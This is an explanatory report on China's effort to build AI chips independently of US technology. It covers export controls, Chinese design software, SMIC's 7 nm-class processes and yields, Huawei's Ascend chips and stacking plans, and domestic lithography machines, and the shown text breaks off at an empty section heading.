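# Can China build a self-sufficient AI chip industry independent of US technology?

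## What would China have to make for itself?

An AI chip is a processor built for the vast amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the best ones in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Most of the memory beside the processor comes from South Korea. Since 2019 the US government and its allies have used export controls, which require companies to get a licence to sell certain goods abroad, to shut China out of the most advanced parts of this supply chain. China is trying to build its own. The telecommunications company Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend, and SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes the processors.

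Analysts disagree about whether this effort can free China from US technology. They disagree partly about the facts, because the companies disclose little. When Huawei launched its newest phones in October 2026, it did not say who makes their processor, according to Che and Baptista's Reuters article *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026), though most observers assume it is SMIC. They also disagree about what "self-sufficient" covers. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency of over 70 percent across the whole chip industry by 2028. Such a figure is hard to interpret, because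 a factory with 95 percent of the machines it needs still cannot make a chip if it lacks an essential one.

### From design software to working chip

A chip starts as code that describes what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors (the switches that do the computing) and the wiring between them.

The foundry prints that layout layer by layer onto a wafer, a thin silicon disc 300 mm across, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. In the printing step, called lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a coating on the wafer, and later steps carve the pattern into the material underneath. The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine a line the machine can print. The best machines China has been able to buy use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nm, with water between the lens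 and the wafer to sharpen the image. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nm, and it has never shipped one to China.

Manufacturers label each generation of their technology with a process node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, and so more computing from the same silicon and power, but the number no longer measures any physical feature of the chip. Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, matters just as much, and foundries keep it confidential. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only 20 work, the factory needs three times as many wafers and three times as much machine time as it would if all 60 worked.

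A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Packaging joins these parts, usually by mounting one or more processor dies and several HBM stacks on a common base with very fine wiring. The last piece is the software that programmers use to run code on the chip. AI developers have built on Nvidia's software, CUDA, for well over a decade, and a lab that moves to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has to adapt and retune its code.

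| Link | Leading foreign supplier | Main Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Empyrean, Univista |
| Processor design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | CXMT |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET, SJ Semiconductor |
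| Programming software | Nvidia (CUDA) | Huawei (CANN) |

The Chinese suppliers in the right-hand column are not necessarily as capable as their foreign counterparts. For example, CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that China's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years. But most of that is ordinary memory, and HBM is harder to make.

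Chipmaking machines are also much easier to keep out of a country than chips or design software, because they are heavy, sell in small lots and are difficult to install and maintain. Chips are small and made by the million, and the same paper argues that design software can very likely cross a border undetected. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million dies for its Ascend 910 processors. Each Ascend 910C uses two of these dies.

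### What the controls cut off

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List on May 16, 2019, after which American firms needed a licence to supply it. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, could at first keep supplying Huawei. In May 2020 the department extended the rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American equipment or software, and TSMC's deliveries ended that September. The Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, had already let ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019. *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain growth* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, now says the US restrictions strengthened China's own suppliers.

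In October 2022 the US widened its controls from one company to the whole country. The new rules covered machines for making advanced chips, and they barred AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. CSIS explains how Nvidia quickly got round the chip limits. US officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They had not realised that Nvidia could blow tiny fuses in a finished chip, a feature intended for working around manufacturing defects. Nvidia used the fuses to slow the A100's data links to below the limit without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. It followed this with the H800, a lightly re-engineered version of the H100.

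Former officials told CSIS that the administration had understood the problem by December 2022. It did not fix the problem until October 2023, when new limits covered both chips and any comparable ones from other makers. In the year between, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though that figure includes some chips of little use for AI.

The December 2024 rule stopped sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, including HBM from South Korean factories, so Huawei could now run short of finished AI chips even when SMIC had processors to supply. In March 2025 the Trump administration blacklisted dozens more Chinese entities. In late May it reportedly ordered Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling design software to China without a licence, and it eased the requirement on July 3, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

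US policy on finished chips has since loosened. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing case by case applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Previously, it had presumed that it would refuse such applications. The barriers around manufacturing have been more durable. China still has no EUV machines from ASML, and in October 2026 Che and Baptista wrote that Huawei was looking for other ways to make processors faster because US restrictions limit its access to cutting-edge chipmaking tools.

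### Independent in what sense?

The loosest standard of independence requires only that a chip be made in China, even if the factory uses foreign machines. SMIC has met that standard for Huawei's advanced processors since at least 2023, when a teardown of a Huawei phone found a Kirin 9000S chip made by SMIC.

A stricter standard allows no foreign dies or memory inside the package. An Ascend 910C with TSMC dies fails this standard, and so would one with a Chinese processor and Korean HBM. Companies often count parts when they make claims of this kind. CSIS cites a tally of 33 Chinese components and 5 foreign ones in Huawei's Pura 70 phones. In September 2026 Huawei went further and declared the processor for its next phones free of American parts (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). That claim doesn't rule out parts from other countries,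 and it doesn't cover the factory where the chip is made. Two weeks later Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told reporters that advanced chipmaking in China relies on DUV machines and that Chinese manufacturers are still working towards EUV. The DUV machines that print the finest layers come from ASML.

The strictest standard of self-sufficiency allows no foreign tools. China would have to make its own lithography machines, the many other machines that etch, coat and inspect wafers, spare parts for all of them, and the design software. Nobody has yet shown an advanced Chinese chip that meets this standard.

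Whether China can replace Nvidia is a separate question from whether it can make AI chips entirely by itself, and depends on how many chips it can supply and how good they are. A country could make an entirely domestic AI chip, but in such small numbers or with such low speed that its AI companies still needed Nvidia. It could also supply those companies well for years with chips made on imported machines. Huawei concedes that it falls short on quantity. Xu said in September 2026 that the company could not make enough of its Ascend 950 chips to meet domestic demand, and Yu said that phones and AI chips draw on the same "very limited" advanced capacity.

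Whether China seems to be succeeding can depend on whether its chips are judged by Chinese customers' needs or against Nvidia's chips. Two CSIS papers agree that Huawei and SMIC are making real progress, that smuggling is a serious problem, and that export controls can slow China but cannot stop it. CSIS's paper on the limits of controls concludes that they are "at best a short-term palliative", because Chinese firms can use workarounds to make products that are nearly as good as Western ones and good enough for Chinese needs, and can then live off the revenue. CSIS's paper on the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek holds that controls can still play a critical part, because its standard is whether Huawei and SMIC become a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. The same Huawei Ascend chip might meet Chinese customers' needs and still be a poor substitute for Nvidia's latest.

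### How far Chinese design software has come

China would have to make its own design software only under the strictest standard of self-sufficiency. American firms dominate this market. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the combined world share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85 percent. TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) puts it at 74 percent for 2024 and cites an estimate of more than 80 percent within China. The two world figures may differ partly because SemiAnalysis includes Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in 2025.

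The hold is strong because the tools are used in sequence, so a design team that replaces one has to rerun every later step. A synthesis program translates the engineers' code into standard circuit blocks. Another program positions the blocks and routes the wires, which takes dozens of attempts over two to three months. Then come the "signoff" checks on signal timing and power supply, and a last program compares the layout with the foundry's rules, which number more than 25,000 at 3 nm. A mistake that isn't caught before manufacture costs $50–100 million at the most advanced nodes and delays the product by six to twelve months, so few teams want to be the first to trust a new program. Kundojjala and colleagues explain that foundries add to the lock-in by telling customers which signoff tools to use. Foundries also work with the software vendors, two years ahead of production, to develop their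 process design kits, the files that describe what a process can manufacture.

Chinese vendors of chip-design software (EDA) have made the most progress at older nodes. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reports that Huawei and local firms built EDA tools for 14 nm and above and finished validating them by 2023. The same report puts China's EDA self-sufficiency at just over 10 percent in 2024. At the end of 2025, adoption of domestic tools was spreading from 28 nm towards 14 nm, while Huawei's AI processors are in the 7 nm to 5 nm class, at least one generation ahead. The brief American ban of 2025 gave Chinese designers a reason to move faster, and The Wire China judged that it had benefited domestic developers.

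In May 2026 Huawei gave those developers a harder problem when it announced the Tau Scaling Law, a plan to improve chips by shortening the time signals take to travel rather than by shrinking transistors, the industry's usual method. The main technique, LogicFolding, stacks circuits that would normally lie flat. Huawei hopes this will let it match the density of 1.4 nm chips by 2031 without the lithography machines it cannot buy. *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) reports that Empyrean has released a program for checking stacked designs and that Peking University researchers have unveiled a prototype design tool, though analysts it cites warn that the work will be hard. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a lack of mature software for stacking was holding LogicFolding back. Huawei's chief EDA scientist, Huang Yu, also said in October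 that design tools were the biggest challenge for the whole approach (Eastmoney, *华为黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具*, 2026).

The most substantial claim so far came on November 24, 2026, at a Huawei forum in Beijing. He Qing, chairman of the Hangzhou software firm Phlexing, said Huawei had linked Phlexing's programs with other Chinese tools into one working chain and tested it on an actual chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The chain centres on two Phlexing signoff tools. GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wiring, which engineers use to work out how signals will travel, and GloryBolt checks that the power supply reaches every part of the chip reliably. Most designers of advanced chips now use Synopsys products for this work.

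Phlexing and Huawei have also been developing a process design kit together since 2024. This may matter more in the long run, because foreign vendors owe much of their position to such kits. The partners added 27 product functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan 30 more for 2027, according to ifeng's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026).

This is progress on the part of the problem that vendors find hardest, getting separate tools to work in one flow. But it is only one project, and the account comes from Huawei's own partner. Neither report identifies the chip or its process node, so it is unclear whether the tool chain can handle an Ascend processor yet. *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, calls the progress of China's EDA companies the biggest unknown in Huawei's plan.

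Most Chinese designers still depend on American software, but that is probably not what limits the supply of AI chips today. Washington lifted its ban on the software within weeks, and copies would be hard to stop at a border. Xu and Yu say Huawei cannot sell more chips because manufacturing capacity is limited.

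## What can SMIC make without EUV machines?

SMIC has published no roadmap for its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly by buying Huawei phones and cutting open their processors. Phone chips are a useful guide to AI chips because the two compete for the same production lines.

### The chip in the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro on August 29, 2023, and TechInsights took one apart within days. It concluded that SMIC had made the processor, the Kirin 9000S, using N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process. TechInsights identified SMIC from features on the die, which was 107 mm², 2 percent larger than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei before the controls. To identify the process, it measured the spacing of the smallest repeated structures: the transistors' gates, their fins (thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current) and the lowest layers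 of wiring. They were closer together than in SMIC's 14 nm process and farther apart than in 5 nm chips. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, a later TechInsights study, lists the hundreds of steps in the process, none of which uses EUV.

Analysts can't work out SMIC's yield from a teardown, because they examine only a chip that worked and can't count the dies SMIC threw away. A teardown also doesn't show what a wafer cost, how many wafers SMIC made, or which companies built the machines.

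CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, which drew on conversations with people in the industry, judged the chip a real advance for China but well behind the state of the art, since TSMC had mass-produced 7 nm chips by 2018, also without EUV. SMIC had sold simpler 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 at the latest. It had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so much of its development came before the October 2022 export controls.

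CSIS was certain that SMIC had used American technology. Experts told CSIS that China's toolmakers combined could not supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm factory needs. CSIS's sources estimated SMIC's yield at about 50 percent, compared with 76 percent for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017. They estimated that SMIC made 35,000 wafers a month across the 14 nm and 7 nm generations, about a third of them at 7 nm.

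### Printing finer lines than the light allows

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and a line is roughly half that wide. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else engineers can do to sharpen the image. For a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25, and 0.28 is a good result for a factory.

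An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35. With k1 at 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm, so the lines can be 80 nm apart. For a standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, the same formula gives a half-pitch of 11.5 nm, though in practice these machines reach about 13 nm.

SMIC makes chips with wiring too fine for any DUV machine to print directly. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a newer Huawei phone chip in SemiAnalysis's laboratory. Several of its middle wiring layers had a pitch of 80–82 nm, which is at the limit of a single DUV exposure, but the layers closest to the transistors had pitches of 40, 38 and 32.5 nm.

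SMIC makes these layers by multipatterning. In the version that Ahmad and Wagner infer, the factory first prints lines at a pitch the machine can handle and coats them with a thin film. It then etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line, and removes the original lines. Two thin walls replace each line, halving the pitch, for example from 80 nm to 40 nm. Repeating the process halves the pitch again. The fins on this chip appear to have started at a pitch of 128 nm and ended at 32 nm.

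Every repetition means more coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. Each wafer spends longer in the factory and takes up more machine time, so the same tools finish fewer wafers a month. The factory also has to align more patterns to within a few nanometres of one another, and each step is another chance to ruin a die. If each step spoiled one die in a thousand, 61 percent of dies would survive a 500-step process and 55 percent would survive a 600-step process.

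Multipatterning also shifts work from lithography machines to other tools, many of them American. In March 2025 CSIS reported that SMIC had enough ASML immersion machines to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month, yet made only 20,000 at 7 nm. It lacked American machines for etching, depositing and inspecting material. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC got many of these in late 2024 and early 2025 from two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had told their American suppliers that they would use the machines only for older chips.

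### From N+2 to N+3

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found SMIC's next process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. It classed N+3 as an improved 7 nm process, with a density still well below that of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm chips.

Ahmad and Wagner compared the same processor family with a chip made on TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process that does use EUV. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, and N6 fits 107.7 million. SMIC reached this density partly by placing each gate's electrical contact directly on top of the transistor instead of beside it, which N6 does not do. The finest wiring on N+3 is also tighter than on Intel's newest processors, at 32.5 nm against 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked, because it concerns a single layer, and Intel can use looser wiring there after moving its power lines to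 the back of the chip.

Transistor density does not translate directly into speed. One of Apple's low-power phone cores does 20 percent more integer arithmetic than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5 watts. Some of that gap is due to Huawei's core design, and some to the newer TSMC processes that Apple uses.

SMIC still has room to improve. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the level of TSMC's N5, which entered mass production in 2020. It would need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer. An N+5 might reach 163.6 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Each of these changes is plausible on its own, but together they make the process slower, more expensive and less tolerant of errors. The research group Epoch AI also expects SMIC to get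 no further than a 5 nm equivalent this decade, and TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense throughout.

### How many of the dies work?

The most detailed public yield figures for a Huawei AI chip come from CSIS, which published them in March 2025. An Ascend 910B die measures 665.61 mm², and about 80 fit on a wafer. One source told CSIS that about 20 percent of the dies, or 16 per wafer, worked fully.

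The Financial Times had reported a yield of about 40 percent a few weeks earlier, citing two people. CSIS's contacts said this was wrong, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked at reduced performance. For comparison, about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (December 2025) put yields on N+3 and N+4 at around 20 percent because of multipatterning, and called N+2 China's most stable advanced process. It did not give the die size, which makes the yield figure hard to use.

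Size matters because a single defect can kill a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. The simplest model of this is

yield = exp(−defect density × area)

A yield of 20 percent on a 665 mm² die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that density, other dies would have the following yields.

| Die | Area | Yield in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | 107 mm² | 77% |
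| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 72% |
| Ascend 950, one of two dies | about 400 mm² | 38% |
| Ascend 910B | 665 mm² | 20% |

This is only an illustration, and it assumes that SMIC makes every die on one process and that defects fall evenly across the wafer. CSIS reports actual phone-chip yields of 50–70 percent, somewhat below what the model predicts, possibly because designers build spare circuits into AI chips so that a large die can still work despite some defects. Epoch AI instead assumes a 70 percent yield for the Kirin 9020 phone chip and calculates a similar defect density of 0.26.

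The model helps explain why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950 than in its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's 2025 flagship. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950's two dies are about 400 mm² each, or 40 percent smaller. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them because of yield, since many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC and the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

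In the model, smaller dies would more than triple the number of chips per wafer, from 8 to about 27. About 140 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer and about 54 of them work, while a wafer of the larger dies yields 16 good ones. Each chip uses two dies. The new chips contain less silicon, but the wafer still delivers about twice as much working silicon in total. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, which is harder to manufacture than N+2. Huawei also has to join the dies in one package, which causes further losses. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) nonetheless describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese firms to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

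### Is SMIC's capacity still the limit?

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of 2025. They estimated that SMIC could by then process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. Ascend would need at most 20,000. They expected high-bandwidth memory to run short first.

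Their figure of "millions of Ascend die per month" from 20,000 wafers cannot be right. At 80 dies a wafer, 20,000 wafers would produce 1.6 million dies, of which 320,000 would work at a 20 percent yield. That is still nearly 4 million working dies a year, so their argument still works if they meant millions a year. Their claim that SMIC could make over a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity also holds up. A million working dies a year, at 16 per wafer, would take about 5,200 wafers a month, or 9 percent of a monthly capacity of 60,000.

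Many other customers want the same wafers. TrendForce names Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba and Baidu among the companies that rely on N+2 for their best chips. It also says SMIC has little room to expand because equipment and spare parts are restricted, and that switching to Chinese tools is making its production lines less stable. In July 2026, Liang and Li called SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC was running at 93.7 percent of capacity and telling customers to expect higher prices. However, that figure covers all of SMIC's factories, including those that make much older chips.

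Huawei's phones also need wafers. CSIS's 2023 paper assumed 550 phone dies per wafer and cited a forecast of 60 million phones a year. At yields of 50–70 percent, those phones would need 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month, nearly as many as Patel and colleagues allow for Ascend. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could make fewer phone chips, since Chinese rivals such as Xiaomi can still buy theirs from TSMC. Huawei has shown little sign of wanting to, and it launched a new range of phones in October 2026.

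SMIC could probably supply Huawei with enough Ascend processors if Beijing or Huawei put them ahead of everything else, but it cannot yet supply everyone who wants advanced chips. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column from July 2026, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity at 43 percent and Cambricon's at 11 percent. If that is roughly right and SMIC has reached 60,000 advanced wafers a month, Huawei gets about 26,000 for its phones, AI chips and everything else. That would be consistent with the shortage its executives described in September.

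New factories could change this. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that factories they believe Huawei owns could together outproduce SMIC as early as 2026. That does not seem to have happened for advanced chips, since James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry in August 2026.

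Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, may also become able to make advanced chips without EUV machines. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong and its affiliate HLMC because the government told it to. A licence would spare Hua Hong years of development, but it would still need to obtain the chipmaking equipment and raise its own yields. If it succeeds, export controls aimed at SMIC's factories will matter less.

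### Stacking instead of shrinking

LogicFolding, a stacking technique Huawei announced in May 2026, is the company's longer-term way to compensate for the lack of EUV machines. It splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, joining their copper pads. A signal can then travel a very short distance to the other die instead of crossing the chip, which saves time and energy, and more transistors fit in the same area.

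The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in September 2026. Huawei claims it has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41 percent less power and has a 13 percent higher top clock speed, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) relays further claims of 24 percent more single-core and 52 percent more multi-core performance. Those performance claims are relative to a phone that uses the Kirin 9020, an N+2 chip, so some of the improvement probably comes from the newer process and not from stacking.

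An independent teardown confirms the stacking. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that Geekerwan, a video channel that tests phones, had a laboratory slice the chip open. The laboratory found a computing die, apparently made on N+3, bonded to a second die, apparently made on N+2, that holds the cache memory and the input and output circuits. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes were used.

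Each major block spans both layers. For example, in the fastest processor core, most of the arithmetic circuits sit directly above the cache that feeds them. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals up through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8 percent of that die's area.

Huawei has so far used the chip only in expensive phones. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents the whole Mate 90 range as using the new approach, but only the top model, the Pro Max, has the Kirin 9050 Pro. The cheapest model uses the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner took apart the Pro version of that chip and found no stacking.

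Huawei's density figures count the transistors in every layer of a chip but the area of only one, so they are a poor measure of how finely SMIC can print. Using the same method, Ahmad and Wagner put a stacked AMD chip due in 2026 at 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 295 million on their reading of Huawei's plans for 2031.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and stacking concentrates that heat in a smaller area and makes it harder to remove. Yield is the other obstacle. At the defect density Epoch AI assumes, 70 percent of Kirin-sized dies work, so about half of two-die stacks would have two good dies. For dies of 800 mm², close to the largest a lithography machine can print, only 12 percent work, so fewer than 2 percent of stacks would. Huawei could avoid much of this loss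 by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding mainly depends on bonding whole wafers, which doesn't allow bad dies to be left out.

Huawei therefore plans to practise LogicFolding on three more generations of phone chips before bringing it to Ascend in 2030. It can buy most of the bonding equipment abroad, because much of it falls outside export controls. The leading suppliers are the Austrian firm EV Group and the Dutch firm Besi. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026. Until Chinese machines are proven, stacking will reduce Huawei's need for EUV while making it depend on another kind of foreign tool. Stacking also uses more of SMIC's scarce advanced capacity, because each folded processor needs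 two dies from those lines instead of one.

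## When could China build its own lithography machines?

China is trying to build its own immersion DUV machines, to replace those SMIC gets from ASML, and EUV machines, which it cannot buy. Domestic DUV machines would let Chinese foundries add capacity at around 7 nm without a Dutch export licence. EUV machines would let them make denser chips in fewer steps.

### What an EUV machine has to do

No ordinary lamp or laser gives enough extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm, so ASML uses molten tin to produce it. Lasers hit the tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 200,000°C, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light.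 Less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections, so the source has to be very powerful.

The mirrors project the pattern onto a wafer on a moving table, called the stage. A chip has dozens of layers, and for each one the stage has to align the wafer with the layers below to within a few nanometres, while moving fast enough to process more than a hundred wafers an hour. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, mask and vacuum system each took about ten years to get close to mass production.

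A laboratory that can make EUV light is still a long way from making chips. To print a working chip, a machine must also direct the light off all its mirrors and align the chip's layers. A prototype can do this slowly, with repairs between attempts, but a factory machine must run day and night for months with few breakdowns and few ruined dies. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001. The first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019.

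### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The team finished it in early 2025, and it had produced EUV light but not yet a working chip. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The team couldn't match ASML's compact design and made the machine bigger to get more power. Reuters relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and no independent expert has described examining the machine.

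The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Both dates are for working chips, not mass production, though some later coverage has confused the two. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), for example, gives 2028 as the year China hopes to start mass production.

The optics are the weakest part. The team has struggled to get anything like the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, each of which takes months to produce. A state institute in Changchun fed the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China will have made meaningful progress if the light source is powerful and reliable enough and doesn't cause too much contamination. He had no doubt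 this was feasible and saw it as a question of time.

The prototype also depends on foreign technology. The team salvages parts from older ASML machines, buys other parts second-hand through intermediaries, and uses export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates, each filmed at their desk, take components apart to learn how they work and earn bonuses for reassembling them. One source said the eventual aim is to make advanced chips on entirely Chinese-made machines.

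### Chinese DUV machines reach production

China has been trying to build DUV machines for much longer. The state-backed firm SMEE was founded in 2002 to make them, but its 90 nm machine, first built in 2011, has hardly sold. This history comes from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which The Substrate and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in June 2026. The forecast quotes a Chinese chip executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run such a machine in its factory.

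A younger firm, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster. Its parent, the toolmaker SiCarrier, has close ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. In 2025 SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion DUV machine, which is meant for 28 nm chips. In July 2026 The Straits Times, citing an unnamed source, reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, is leading production. Aishengna has absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT are expected to receive the first ones.

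The source called this mass production, but ASML makes about 130 immersion DUV machines a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need nine years to match that capacity, even if its machines were just as productive. The same source said the machines need further testing and are still far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts also warned that building a handful of machines does not show that a company can build ones fit for high-volume manufacturing, which have to stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

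These machines may not be fully Chinese either. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that the first Chinese-made advanced DUV machine, which Yuliangsheng co-developed, uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so if the report is right, the machine depends on a foreign part that its makers can't openly reorder. Huawei is funding the suppliers and helping to get their machines into factories. Factory use could matter as much as the design, because toolmakers find and fix most faults by running real wafers.

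### A 15-watt light source

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of the source's components are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability the main obstacles. ASML's first machines for mass production had sources of about 250 watts, and its newer ones are more powerful. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long as at 250.

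The claim of domestic parts is the more interesting one, given how much of the Shenzhen prototype is foreign. But the company has shown only a light source, not the mirrors and stage that a lithography machine also needs. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-funded projects also have to show results.

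Chinese researchers are also trying other ways of making the light. One method starts heating the tin with a laser and finishes with an electrical discharge, though TrendForce reports doubts that it can match the performance and reliability of ASML's method. A group linked to Tsinghua University wants to use a particle accelerator and has reportedly received money for a test site. Either approach could save time if it worked, but China would still need to build the rest of the machine.

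### What the forecasts predict

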